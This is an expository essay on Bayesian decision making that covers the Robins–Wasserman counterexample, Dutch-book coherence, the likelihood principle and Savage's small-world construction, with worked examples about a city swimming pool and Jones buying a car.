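# Small-world and big-world Bayesian decision making, and the Robins–Wasserman counterexample

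## Priors, coherence and the question of how much to model

Bayesian decision theory is an account of how to act without knowing all the facts. A person puts probabilities on whatever is uncertain, revises them as data come in, and picks the act that does best on average under the revised probabilities. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about how much of the world those probabilities must cover.

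Suppose a city wants to know what share of its residents would use a new swimming pool. Staff interview 100 residents at random, and 80 say yes. A statistician could treat the share as the only unknown, start with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and estimate it as 81/102, or about 0.79. But twenty yes-or-no features (has children, owns a car and so on) divide residents into 2²⁰ kinds, a little over a million, and each kind may differ in how likely its members are to use the pool. Let θ(x) be the unknown chance that a resident with features x would use it. If all the kinds are equally common, the citywide share, ψ, is the plain average of the million or so values of θ(x). Must the statistician have beliefs about all of these values, or only about ψ?

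Suppose the statistician models all million chances θ(x) and gives each one an independent uniform prior between 0 and 1. This prior expresses ignorance about each θ(x) but near certainty about their average, ψ, because an average of a million independent quantities hardly varies. Before the first interview, the statistician is already practically certain that ψ lies between 0.499 and 0.501. The 100 interviews almost certainly reach 100 different kinds of resident, so they change the estimates of only 100 of the million chances. After the survey, the estimate of ψ is 0.50001.

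*The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a medical example of this kind. In it, 80 of 100 patients have the good outcome, but a prior that lets survival chances vary too freely from patient to patient keeps the estimated average near 0.5 whatever the data. The author fixes this by drawing the overall average first and then the individual chances around it, but doubts that such fixes extend to more complicated questions about the same patients.

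Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, doubts that anyone can hold an honest view about even a thousand parameters. One reason is that two priors can look alike and still disagree completely about something important. In the pool case, one prior might centre each θ(x) on 0.50 and another on 0.51. Nobody's opinions about childless car owners are precise enough to choose between them, yet the probability that ψ exceeds 0.505 is almost 0 under the first prior and almost 1 under the second.

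### A decision table with numbers

The usual vocabulary comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* has a compact account of it. A state is a way the world might be that the chooser cannot control. A consequence is what the chooser ends up with and cares about. An act assigns a consequence to every state. Here is the city's problem, cut down to two states and two acts:

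| | 60% would use the pool | 30% would use the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −80 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 |

The entries are utilities, which measure how good the city considers each consequence. Their zero point and unit are arbitrary. Suppose that before seeing the data, the city gives the first state a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6. These probabilities are its prior. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Building has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−80) = −8, and not building has an expected utility of 0, so the city should not build.

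Now suppose staff run a small pilot survey, and six of ten residents say yes. The likelihood of a state is the probability of those answers if that state is true. For a particular sequence of six yeses and four noes, it is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, about 0.00119, in the first state and 0.3⁶ × 0.7⁴, about 0.000175, in the second. To apply Bayes' theorem, the city multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to add up to 1. This gives posterior probabilities of 0.82 for the first state and 0.18 for the second. The expected utility of building is now about 68, so the city should build.

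Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms chooses as if following this rule with one particular set of probabilities. The table leaves out nearly everything about the city, including the other things the city could do with the land. Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world. He called the full problem, which includes every relevant distinction, the grand world.

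Bayesians also differ over what a prior is for. Ritov describes the statistician Dennis Lindley's position that all uncertainty, including uncertainty about parameters, takes the form of a probability distribution. A prior of this kind is a belief prior, which represents what a person believes before seeing the data, whatever question comes up later. Other Bayesians accept a task-specific prior, chosen because it gives good answers to a particular question. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) draws a similar distinction between Bayesians whose priors reflect their beliefs and pragmatic Bayesians who use priors to generate procedures.

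### Coherence

The standard argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes a statement S and its denial each to degree 0.51. That person will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is false. Together the tickets cost $1.02 and return $1 whether or not S is true.

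A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two theorems that connect coherence to probability. If someone's betting odds break the probability axioms, a Dutch book can be made against them. If the odds obey the axioms, no Dutch book is possible, given suitable limits on which bets count.

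The Dutch book argument is weak as practical advice, because a person can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who takes the wrong side gives an incoherent bettor a sure gain. Ramsey and de Finetti, who introduced the argument, thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, so for them the lost two cents are a sign that the bettor's beliefs contradict each other.

That symptom can appear between two models that each obey the axioms. Let S be the statement that more than half the residents would use the pool. A planner working on the pool builds a small model in which S has probability 0.51, so its denial has probability 0.49. A month later, having learned nothing relevant, the same planner builds a different small model for the parks budget, in which the denial has probability 0.51. The planner will buy the ticket on S when using the first model and the ticket on its denial when using the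 second. Two models are coherent with each other only if at least one joint probability distribution agrees with both.

Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, however. The statistician who put independent uniform priors on a million people's chances of saying yes, heard 80 yeses in 100 interviews and estimated the average chance as 0.50001 is coherent, and no bookmaker could be sure of profiting from their bets. Whether someone's small models fit together is therefore a separate question from whether a single large model gives good answers, and a person can do well on either one and badly on the other.

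### The likelihood principle

*The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) defines the principle roughly as the claim that all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity lies in the likelihood function for the observed data. Results that could have occurred but did not are irrelevant.

The textbook illustration, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) also uses, compares two plans for collecting the same data. In the ten pilot interviews, the interviewer may have planned to stop after ten, or to stop at the fourth no, which happened to come in the tenth interview. The probability of six yeses and four noes is 210 × ψ⁶(1 − ψ)⁴ under the first plan and 84 × ψ⁶(1 − ψ)⁴ under the second. The constants 210 and 84 disappear when the city rescales its probabilities, so the posterior is 0.82 either way. The p-value from a significance test, however, depends on the plan. It is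 the probability, if some hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and the two plans allow different extreme results. Against the hypothesis that ψ is 0.3, the p-value is 0.047 under the first plan and 0.025 under the second.

An example from Berger and Wolpert shows why someone might want to ignore results that could have occurred but didn't. An instrument gives two independent readings, each either one unit above or one unit below the true value with equal probability. If the readings differ, the true value is exactly halfway between them. If they agree, it is one unit above or below them, and guessing "below" is right half the time. Over many repetitions, this method is correct 75% of the time. But anyone who has seen the readings knows whether the current answer is certain or has only a 50% chance of being right, so reporting 75% confidence would be silly.

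In 1962 Allan Birnbaum gave the likelihood principle a more formal defence by deriving it from two principles that more statisticians accept. The first, sufficiency, is that a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the unknown can replace the data. The second, conditionality, is that experiments nobody performed have no bearing on the conclusion. For example, if a coin toss sends a sample to a laboratory in New York, the accuracy of the laboratory in California that might have received it should not matter. People still argue about the derivation. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) reports that nobody has identified a specific flaw in the proof despite long discussion, while *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* offers cases in which data violate the likelihood principle although both premises hold.

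A Bayesian doesn't have to settle that dispute. Once the prior is fixed, data affect the posterior only through the likelihood, so Bayesian inference automatically obeys the likelihood principle. The principle also drew some people to Bayesian statistics. Savage, for example, reported coming to take it "seriously only through recognition of the likelihood principle". A method that violates the principle is therefore a problem for a committed Bayesian, even if it works very well.

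### What it means for an estimate to work

Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how it would perform over repeated samples under each possible truth. The weakest guarantee they usually ask for is consistency, which means that the estimate gets arbitrarily close to the truth, whatever it is, once the sample is large enough. The sample size needed may depend on the truth, which is unknown.

Uniform consistency removes that loophole. It requires that, for any desired accuracy, a single sample size be enough for every possible truth in the model. In the example of the coherent statistician with the million uniform chances, staff will have met every kind of resident many times after some tens of millions of interviews, so the data will swamp the prior and the estimate of ψ will be right. More kinds only require more interviews, so the method is consistent for any finite number of kinds.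 But for any number of interviews, some population has enough kinds of resident to keep the estimate near 0.5, so the consistency is not uniform across populations. Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, care about uniformity because it connects guarantees about infinite samples to the finite sample a statistician has.

Ritov shows that if any uniformly consistent estimator exists, then every prior leads to a posterior that settles near the truth, for nearly all truths. But "nearly all" is measured by the prior, so Ritov describes Bayes procedures as consistent "only on their own terms". Under the prior that makes the million chances uniform, nearly all truths have ψ very close to 0.5, and the posterior works well for those. A city where ψ is 0.8 is about a thousand standard deviations from what the statistician expected.

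It also matters how fast an estimator's error shrinks as the sample grows. An estimator has the root-n rate if its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, n. The share of yeses in a random sample has this property. When ψ is 0.5, its typical error is about 0.05 with 100 interviews and 0.005 with 10,000. Some methods are far slower. If an error shrinks like one over the logarithm of n, the same increase in sample size only halves it. Wasserman writes in *Frasian Inference* (2012) that in the Robins–Ritov example, a frequentist interval shrinks at the root-n rate, while a Bayesian region that covers the truth as often as it should can shrink no faster than logarithmically.

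### Robins, Ritov and Wasserman

The example first appeared in 1997 in the journal *Statistics in Medicine*, in Robins and Ritov's *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*. It concerns a survey that records each unit's outcome with a known probability, π(x), that depends on the unit's features. Those probabilities cancel out of the likelihood for θ(x), yet Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator of the population mean can be uniformly consistent without using them. They ask in the abstract whether this is a "fatal blow to the likelihood principle".

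James Robins (often misspelled "Robbins") came to statistics from medicine. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*), Robins's only degree beyond high school is an M.D. While helping to run an occupational health clinic at Yale, Robins testified in workers' compensation cases and was regularly asked whether a chemical at work had more probably than not caused a worker's illness or death. Robins took biostatistics classes to learn how to answer, but found that biostatisticians mostly declined to discuss the question. Robins's interest in known sampling probabilities grew out of this work on cause and effect, since the experimenter in a randomised trial also knows the probabilities with which treatments are assigned. Ya'acov Ritov is a mathematical statistician at the University of Michigan who previously spent many years at the Hebrew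 University of Jerusalem.

Larry Wasserman, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, made the example famous. In a 2000 article, he and Robins drew a sharper conclusion, that any procedure with good frequentist properties in this problem must violate the likelihood principle. Wasserman's textbook *All of Statistics* (2004) gave a simpler version. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022), a blog post, credits him with replacing the continuous range of features with a finite number of groups. Many readers met the example only in the textbook or on Wasserman's blog, which is why it is also called the Robins–Wasserman counterexample. The 2012 post by Robins and Wasserman replied to the economist and Nobel laureate Christopher Sims, who had written *On An Example of Larry Wasserman* and proposed Bayesian ways around the example.

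## Savage's construction of a small world from a grand world

In the city's decision table, building a pool that 60% of residents would use has a utility of 100. That number is an average over possibilities the table leaves out. For example, the pool would be worth less if energy prices doubled or a nearby town opened a better one. In section 5.5 of the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) asked when a person can treat such averages as fixed consequences and still get the right probabilities.

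Savage started from an extreme idealisation, in which a person makes a single decision, once and for all, about how to live. Nobody decides like this, so the theory is realistic only if some of the separate decisions into which people divide their lives work like smaller versions of this grand decision. For want of a better method, Savage proposed to identify them by talking about the grand decision "tongue in cheek".

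### Jones buys a car

In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or remain without a car. In the simplest analysis, he is choosing between three certain enjoyments. But the convertible is fragile, and makes up for it only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country. He would not buy a car if he expected illness in the family to leave him short of money. If he feared high inflation, he would gladly buy almost any durable goods. What Jones gets from owning the convertible depends on facts he does not know, so owning it is more like an act than a consequence.

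Savage then offers Jones tickets in several lotteries whose possible prizes are the sedan, the convertible, $1,000 and nothing. A small-world state is now an assignment of a prize to each ticket. The small-world consequences are the four prizes, and accepting a particular ticket is a small-world act. Even "nothing" is not a sure consequence, since life without a car can go well or badly.

The general construction starts from a grand world, whose consequences are numbers, the utilities that the person finally gets. The person has a probability distribution P over its states and ranks grand-world acts by expected utility. To build a small world from this, Savage takes three steps:

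1. He groups the grand-world states into sets and calls each set a small-world state.
2. He picks a finite number of grand-world acts and calls them small-world consequences.
3. He defines a small-world act as a rule that assigns one of these consequences to each small-world state.

Every small-world act therefore corresponds to a grand-world act. Each grand-world state belongs to a small-world state, to which the act assigns a small-world consequence. The act's result in the grand-world state is whatever that consequence yields there. Savage stipulates that the person ranks small-world acts exactly as they would rank the corresponding grand-world acts, so nobody can choose wrongly in such a small world. Mistakes arise when someone infers probabilities from the choices.

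A cash prize fits this scheme less neatly, because $1,000 lets Jones choose among many purchases. Savage replaced each such set with its best option, but admitted that the more complicated analysis was closer to correct.

Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, explains the construction with Glenn Shafer's version of the omelet example, from *Savage Revisited* (1986). A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be good or rotten. In the small world, a six-egg omelet is a single consequence. But the guest can tell eggs less than 36 hours old from older ones, so the omelet is a better or worse meal depending on how fresh the eggs are. The small-world state "good" is likewise a set of two states, "good and fresh" and "good and stale". If each of these has a probability of 1/6, the probability of "good" should be 1/3.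 Drechsler points out that inferring the probability of "good" from the cook's choices can give a different answer.

### How correct choices can imply wrong probabilities

For example, suppose the prize in Jones's lottery instead depends on whether his employer moves to a site with no bus service. Jones thinks the probability of a move is 1/2. Either car would be worth twice as much to him after a move, because he would drive to work every day. The table gives the average grand-world utility of each prize in each state.

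| | Employer moves | Employer stays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sedan | 20 | 10 |
| Convertible | 24 | 12 |

Ticket A gives Jones the sedan if the employer moves, ticket B gives him the sedan if the employer stays, and each gives him nothing otherwise. Ticket A is worth ½ × 20 = 10 and ticket B is worth ½ × 10 = 5, so Jones takes ticket A. An observer who assumes that a sedan is worth the same to Jones in both states will conclude that he thinks a move is more likely than not.

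The observer can quantify this with a third ticket, which gives Jones the sedan if a wheel of fortune stops in a region covering a fraction r of its rim, whatever the employer does. The sedan is worth 15 on average, so the ticket is worth 15r, and Jones is indifferent between it and ticket A when r is 2/3. Comparing a bet with a wheel is a standard way to measure a belief, and here it gives a probability of 2/3 for a move to which Jones assigns 1/2.

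The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. Write P(s) for the grand-world probability of the small-world state s, and u(c, s) for the average grand-world utility of the consequence c given s. If an act yields the consequence f(s) in state s, its expected utility is

Σ P(s) u(f(s), s),

where Σ means the sum over all small-world states. Now suppose that the utilities factor as

u(c, s) = k(s)V(c) + b(s).

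Here V(c) is a value that depends only on the consequence, k(s) is a positive number for how much the consequences matter in state s, and b(s) is how good or bad s is whatever the consequence. The expected utility of the act becomes

Σ P(s)k(s)V(f(s)) + Σ P(s)b(s).

The second sum is the same for every act, so it cannot affect a choice. If a move also meant a tedious commute that cost Jones 30 units whatever he drove, for example, every ticket would lose 15 units and their order would stay the same. Dividing the first sum by the total of P(s)k(s) over all states does not change the order either. What remains is

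Σ Q(s)V(f(s)), where Q(s) = P(s)k(s) / Σ P(t)k(t),

and the sum in the denominator runs over all small-world states t. This is an ordinary expected utility, but with the probabilities Q instead of P. Jones has P = 1/2 for each state, k = 2 if the employer moves and k = 1 if it stays. The products are 1 and 1/2, which add up to 3/2, so Q is 2/3 for a move and 1/3 for staying.

Savage derives Q differently. He takes two consequences, one better than the other, multiplies the probability of an event by the average advantage of the better consequence given that event, and divides by its average advantage overall. With the sedan and nothing as the two consequences, this is ½ × 20 / 15, or 2/3 again. His equations also imply that if a person's small-world choices satisfy all his postulates, the utilities must factor in this way, with k(s) equal to Q(s)/P(s).

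### Microcosms and pseudo-microcosms

Savage calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if the person's preferences in it satisfy his seven postulates. He calls it a microcosm if the probabilities and utilities that follow from those preferences also agree with the grand world's.

Three of the postulates hold in any small world, because its preferences come from the grand world and its consequences are finite in number. The other four impose real conditions:

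- P3: the person ranks the consequences in the same order whichever small-world event occurs.
- P4: which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: the person is not indifferent between all the consequences.
- P6: the states divide into events as improbable as one likes.

Jones's two-state table fails P6, but Savage also gives a mathematical example with enough states to satisfy it. The grand-world states are the points of a square with sides of length 1, and P is uniform over the square. Each small-world state is a vertical line through the square, so it specifies a point's horizontal position but not its height. The consequences are nothing and several multiples of one prize, whose value varies from point to point. The person's preferences satisfy all seven postulates, and Q weights each vertical line by the average value of the prize along it. If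 the prize is worth 2 everywhere in the left half and 1 everywhere in the right half, P gives the left half a probability of 1/2 and Q gives it 2/3, the same probabilities as in Jones's example.

In any pseudo-microcosm, the expected grand-world utility of a consequence also works as its small-world utility, which Savage found "somewhat surprising". For Jones, these expected utilities are 0 for nothing, 15 for the sedan and 18 for the convertible, which are proportional to the values V.

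Using Q does Jones no harm while he is choosing only among car tickets, and new evidence does not reveal the problem. Suppose he hears a rumour that is twice as likely if the employer is going to move as if it is not, and that tells him nothing else about what a car is worth. Bayes' theorem raises P from 1/2 to 2/3 and Q from 2/3 to 4/5. Multiplying the new P by k and rescaling also gives 4/5, so Q still leads to the right choice of ticket.

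Using Q in a different problem can lead to a bad decision. Suppose that, before the rumour, a colleague offers Jones a bet that gains him 4 units of utility if the employer moves and loses him 6 if it stays, regardless of which car he has. With a probability of 1/2, the bet has an expected utility of −1, so Jones should refuse it. An analyst who inferred Jones's beliefs from his choices of car tickets would use 2/3 instead, calculate an expected utility of about 0.67, and wrongly advise him to take the bet.

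A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm if the average advantage of one consequence over another is the same given every small-world event, which means that k is constant. Savage notes that checking a single pair of consequences that differ in value is enough. The condition would therefore hold if two consequences of different value were constants in the grand world.

More varied prizes can help expose a bad small world. Suppose we add a cash prize worth 8 to Jones in both states. He would rather bet on a move when the prize is the sedan, but he doesn't care which way he bets when the prize is cash, which breaks P4. If the cash is worth 12 instead, he prefers the sedan to the cash after a move and the cash to the sedan otherwise, which breaks P3. In either case Jones learns that something is wrong with his small world, but not which prize is causing the problem. Even cash can vary in value between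 states. If the employer would move only in a boom that pushed up prices, $1,000 would buy less in that state.

### Two descriptions of the same choices

A utility is state-dependent if the same consequence is worth different amounts in different states. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) cites an exchange in which Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of difficulties in this area, particularly with the assumption that utilities do not depend on the state.

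Two descriptions fit Jones's choices equally well. In one, a move has a probability of 1/2, and the sedan is worth 20 after a move and 10 otherwise. In the other, a move has a probability of 2/3, and the sedan is always worth 15. Ticket A is worth 10 and ticket B is worth 5 under both descriptions, which also give matching values for every other ticket with these prizes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) argue in *State-dependent utilities* that Savage's small-world problem is just a case of two equivalent descriptions that treat different acts as constant. Savage's theorem gives a unique set of probabilities only after someone has decided what counts as a constant.

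Schervish and colleagues prove that a person's preferences can identify a unique state-dependent utility even if no prize has a constant value across states. Their proof requires a new, hypothetical kind of act, in which a separate experiment determines both the prize and the state. Jones would have to compare gambles that decide whether his employer moves as well as whether he gets a car. His answers would show that a car adds twice as much utility if his employer moves. Dividing Q by k then gives 1/3 for each state, and rescaling these values so that they sum to 1 gives the correct probability of 1/2.

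Nobody can offer Jones a gamble that moves his employer, so he can only say what he would choose. This is a problem because one attraction of Savage's theory was that it derived probabilities from preferences among acts a person might really face.

### Savage's hope

Savage thought the chance of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a true microcosm was remote. He had in mind cases like a lottery in which someone draws numbered tickets from a drum. The numbers make no difference to an ordinary person's life except through the rules of the lottery, so a car or $1,000 is worth the same whichever number comes up. More precisely, the events in the small world are statistically independent of the acts that serve as prizes. Savage admitted that he could not analyse the source of confidence in such cases.

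The lottery is a favourable example. People mostly ask statisticians about epidemics, harvests or the demand for swimming pools, and these matter because they change what other things are worth. If 60% of a city's residents would use a pool, the city may have many young families, and then playgrounds and schools are also worth more. The city's k would be larger in that state, so its choices between such projects would make it seem more confident that the state holds than it is.

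Savage was not satisfied with his own condition, writing that it seemed "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". Finding two constant consequences does not avoid this problem, because using the idea of a grand-world consequence already means taking the grand world seriously. Savage credits a conversation with Francesco Brambilla for making him see this. He called the lack of a usable criterion "ground for caution". Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, goes further and reads Savage as restricting the entire theory to small worlds.

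### Shafer's argument by analogy

Shafer rejected the comparison with a grand world altogether. According to Drechsler, Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction" and objected that nobody can verify whether small-world probabilities agree with it. In Shafer's own account, people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small worlds in which they make these judgements. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy, comparing the decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. The analogy may be unconvincing, and sometimes another kind of argument is better.

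This explains what is wrong with 2/3 without mentioning a grand world. A gambler's winnings are worth the same whichever number comes up, but Jones's car is worth more in one state than in the other, so the analogy between the car lottery and gambling fails.

Jones has a harder decision when he has two analogies. Suppose one adviser constructs a small world with cars as prizes and gets a probability of 2/3 for the move, while another uses cash and gets 1/2. If both arguments seem reasonable by themselves, Jones needs some way of deciding which analogy is closer to a game of chance. He could ask how much the value of each prize depends on things that its small world leaves out. This is Savage's question in more modest language, but Jones can settle for a rough answer, whereas Savage's definition requires exact agreement with probabilities that nobody has written down.

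### Refining the small world

The philosopher James M. Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), required small-world judgements to hold under refinement, that is, when the person describes the problem in more detail. Joyce also used small worlds to test decision theories. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) describes his argument that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory is inadequate because it does not apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life.

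Jones's 2/3 fails the refinement test. Suppose he splits "sedan" into two more detailed consequences: a sedan he drives every day, worth 20, and a sedan that mostly sits in the garage, worth 10. He then finds a bet on the move with the first sedan as the prize just as attractive as a bet against the move with the same prize, so the probability of a move is again 1/2.

But Jones has to pick the right refinement. If he had split his states by tomorrow's weather instead, a car would still have been worth twice as much after a move, and his choices would still have implied 2/3. He might have refined the problem several times in this way, becoming more confident of a wrong number each time. A judgement can pass any number of such tests and fail the next, and only the grand world contains all the refinements.

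With the helpful refinement, Jones also has to imagine a strange prize. To bet against the move, he has to imagine that he can take the bus but still drives a car every day, and that the car is worth as much to him as it would be after a move. Savage's theory includes many such imaginary prizes.

### Gaifman and Liu's simpler system

Savage's proof needs a constant act for every consequence, meaning an act that produces that consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, show how odd this is with a traveller who goes to the airport and finds that the flight has been cancelled. If the flight leaves as usual, the consequence is arriving by plane at a certain time, which is impossible if the flight is cancelled. The constant-act assumption still requires the traveller to evaluate an act that delivers that consequence, or one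 with the same utility, in both states.

Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough if the person is not indifferent between them. Their theorem assigns a utility to every consequence that some available act could produce with positive probability. Expected utility then determines the person's preferences among all acts with finitely many possible consequences. The theorem does not cover acts with infinitely many consequences, but they argue that this doesn't matter in practice because real decisions involve a finite number of options.

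Gaifman and Liu also simplify the events, deriving the probabilities using only finite combinations of them. Savage's proof requires the person to have preferences about bets on infinite combinations of events, which Savage thought might seem peculiar but saw no way to avoid. Gaifman and Liu also outline how to extend a finite model that satisfies the first five postulates to an infinite one that satisfies P6. So a person could start with something close to Jones's small table and still have a complete theory of probability and utility.

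This makes the theory much easier to believe as an account of what people can imagine, but it helps less with Savage's problem, because someone still has to choose the two constant acts. If Jones chooses "nothing whatever happens" and "the sedan whatever happens", his preferences can satisfy all the postulates, and the derived probability of a move is 2/3. If he chooses two acts whose value really is constant, the derived probability is 1/2. Savage needed these same two constant acts for a true microcosm, and the theorem gives no way to identify them.

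### Checking a small world against a larger one

Savage, Joyce and anyone who looks for true constants face the same regress. To check a small world, Jones builds a larger one that includes some of what the first left out. But that is also a small world, so he needs a still larger one to check it. The grand world would end the regress, but Drechsler doubts that the idea makes sense. Any model leaves something out, and since any detail might matter, a grand-world model has no principled place to stop short of the world itself. Savage had doubts too. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes a letter to Aumann in which Savage wrote of an ultimate analysis that "probably it does not exist".

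Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, study a person who gradually becomes aware of more possibilities, and ask when that person's current model is an adequate small world. They derive conditions on beliefs and preferences that separate the propositions the person is aware of from the rest. If these conditions hold, the person does not need to know the details of what the model leaves out. But it is hard to see how someone could check the conditions for possibilities they have never thought of.

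Modica drops the comparison and argues that small decisions do not quite work like the grand one. In his system, people suspect that their models are incomplete and allow for it. An act that leads to a good consequence in every state the person can think of is worth a little less than the consequence itself, and an act that leads to a bad one is worth a little more. The adjustment depends on a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a measure of the person's trust in the model. With a trust of 0.9 and a neutral point of 0, an act that seems certain to bring a consequence worth 100 is worth 90, and one that seems certain to bring −80 is worth −72. The city could use a number like this to hedge its decision about the pool, but it would have to know how much its table had left out to know whether 0.9 was the right amount of trust.

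## One prior for everything, or a new model for each problem

A person could avoid the regress by never building a small world. They would hold one prior over everything uncertain and use it for swimming pools, cars and anything else. Nobody has written such a prior down. Bayesians disagree about whether to try to reason as if they had one or to build a new model for each problem and discard it afterwards.

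### The case for a single prior

Lindley defended using one prior for everything. He held that all uncertainty is probability, so a statistician can answer every question with the same method, by taking the joint distribution of everything relevant, conditioning on the data, and averaging over the quantities that are not of interest. The method does not specify where one problem ends and the next begins. Neither does the betting argument, since a bookmaker can combine a ticket about the pool with a ticket about the parks budget.

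*The trouble with Bayes (draft)* adds that choosing a decision rule can seem arbitrary without a prior. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to decide whether it is fair. The number of heads can take 11 values, and a decision rule assigns "fair" or "weighted" to each, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible rules. Many are silly, but according to the draft there is no obvious way to pick the best of the rest, because how well a rule performs depends on the unknown coin. A prior settles which rule to use. Someone who starts out 99.9999% sure that the coin is fair should call it fair whatever happens, because even ten heads in a row are at most 1,024 times as likely with a weighted coin as with a fair one.

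But the Bayesian also has to choose a model and a prior. If there are a million reasonable models for a problem, a Bayesian who invents one on the spot can reach a million different conclusions. The author concludes that this Bayesian is as open to suspicion as any frequentist. A universal prior would remove the choice. An economist using one would fit a straight line to data only if everything learned before made a linear relationship probable.

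The essay illustrates this with a medical example. Researchers train a program to predict whether cancer patients will survive, and it correctly predicts the outcome for 990 of 1,000 new patients. A Bayesian with a small model puts a uniform prior on the program's accuracy and concludes, with 99% probability, that it lies between about 97.9% and 99.6%. Then a second team publishes a similar program, whose accuracy is surely related to the first's, and later a biological theory explains why the first program works. The small model includes neither the second program nor the theory. In a single large model, the unknown would be human biology. Each program's accuracy would follow from the biology, so any discovery about one program would bear on the other. The author admits having no idea what interval such a model would give for the first program, but guesses that it would be very different.

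The author also could not find a convincing example of anyone putting even a small part of their beliefs into a prior, and eventually lost faith in the idea. People sometimes quickly accept discoveries they could not have imagined, and a universal prior would have to allow for all of these in advance. Philosophers such as Deborah Mayo object that two people, each with their own universal prior, could still disagree. The author does not mind this when making personal decisions, but concedes that it may be a problem in science. A universal prior would make one person's answers consistent with each other, but that person would still have to make an arbitrary choice at the start of their life.

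### Savage's two proverbs

Savage summed up the two courses with a pair of proverbs. "Look before you leap" means surveying every policy one might follow in every possible state and choosing one now, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means leaving later problems for later. Savage thought there was some truth in both. Taken to its extreme, the first would require people to choose a policy for the rest of their lives in every detail, which he called "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers. People cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He still made the first proverb the subject of his book, because dealing with problems one at a time means finding a world small enough that people can look before they leap.

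Binmore quotes the same two phrases as Savage's verdict on using his theory outside a small world, which slightly overstates what Savage wrote. Savage was ridiculing an impossible amount of planning, and did not argue that someone who could do the planning would go wrong. The difference matters little in practice, since people cannot follow a theory if they cannot carry out its first step.

Binmore's own argument starts with where priors come from. In the textbooks, a person has a prior and calculates posteriors from it. Binmore reads Savage as working in the opposite direction. A planner imagines each way the evidence might turn out and asks what they would believe in that case. These snap judgements usually conflict. For example, the planner might give a probability of 0.4 to the state in which 60% of residents would use the pool, and expect to raise it to 0.6 if six of the ten residents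 in the pilot survey said yes. These judgements are inconsistent given the likelihoods, because a prior of 0.4 gives a posterior of 0.82, and a posterior of 0.6 requires a prior of 0.18. The planner has to decide which judgement to trust, or may realise that residents exaggerate how often they would swim, which changes the likelihoods. Once all the judgements are consistent, they imply a single prior, and Bayes' theorem only serves to recover the posteriors from it so that the planner doesn't have to remember them all.

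On this account, the planner does nearly all the thinking before applying the theorem, and can finish it only if the world is small. A planner can consider all 1,024 possible sequences of ten yes-or-no answers, especially if only the total matters. In science, nobody can list all the possible findings. Binmore remarks that no one would expect Isaac Newton to have worked out in advance what to believe if a photon could be in two places at once. People would be foolish not to think again after an event they had never considered, such as the credit crunch of 2007–2008. Their new opinion may differ from the one Bayes' theorem gives, and Binmore sees nothing irrational in that.

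Binmore also doubts that consistency should always come first. Quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but physicists keep both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. Lindley could reply that physicists regard the contradiction as a problem and are looking for a theory that removes it. Binmore agrees that they are looking for one, but points out that they do not give up accurate predictions for consistency in the meantime.

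These arguments are not objections to everyday Bayesian statistics. Binmore doesn't object to a prior if similar priors have worked well in similar problems, and he accepts Bayesian decision theory in game theory because a game is almost by definition a small world. Critics of the single prior also need a better way of handling large worlds. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, accuses supporters of a rival psychological theory of a double standard, because they criticized probabilistic approaches for failing at grand-world problems but praised their own theory for how it handled small-world ones.

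### A billion states

Grant and Quiggin describe a state by listing which of a set of yes-or-no statements are true, such as whether the fourth named storm of the year is a category five hurricane that hits Galveston. If 30 such statements bear on a decision, there are 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion, and a prior must give each one a probability. At one state per second without a break, assigning these probabilities would take 34 years, and with 40 statements it would take 35,000 years.

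One shortcut is to assume that the 30 statements are independent, so that 30 probabilities are enough. But independence is a strong opinion too. The statistician in the pool survey was so sure of an average near 0.5 because the million chances were independent under the prior. A milder shortcut is to let the probability of each statement depend directly on at most three others. This takes at most 240 numbers, but someone still has to decide which others each statement depends on.

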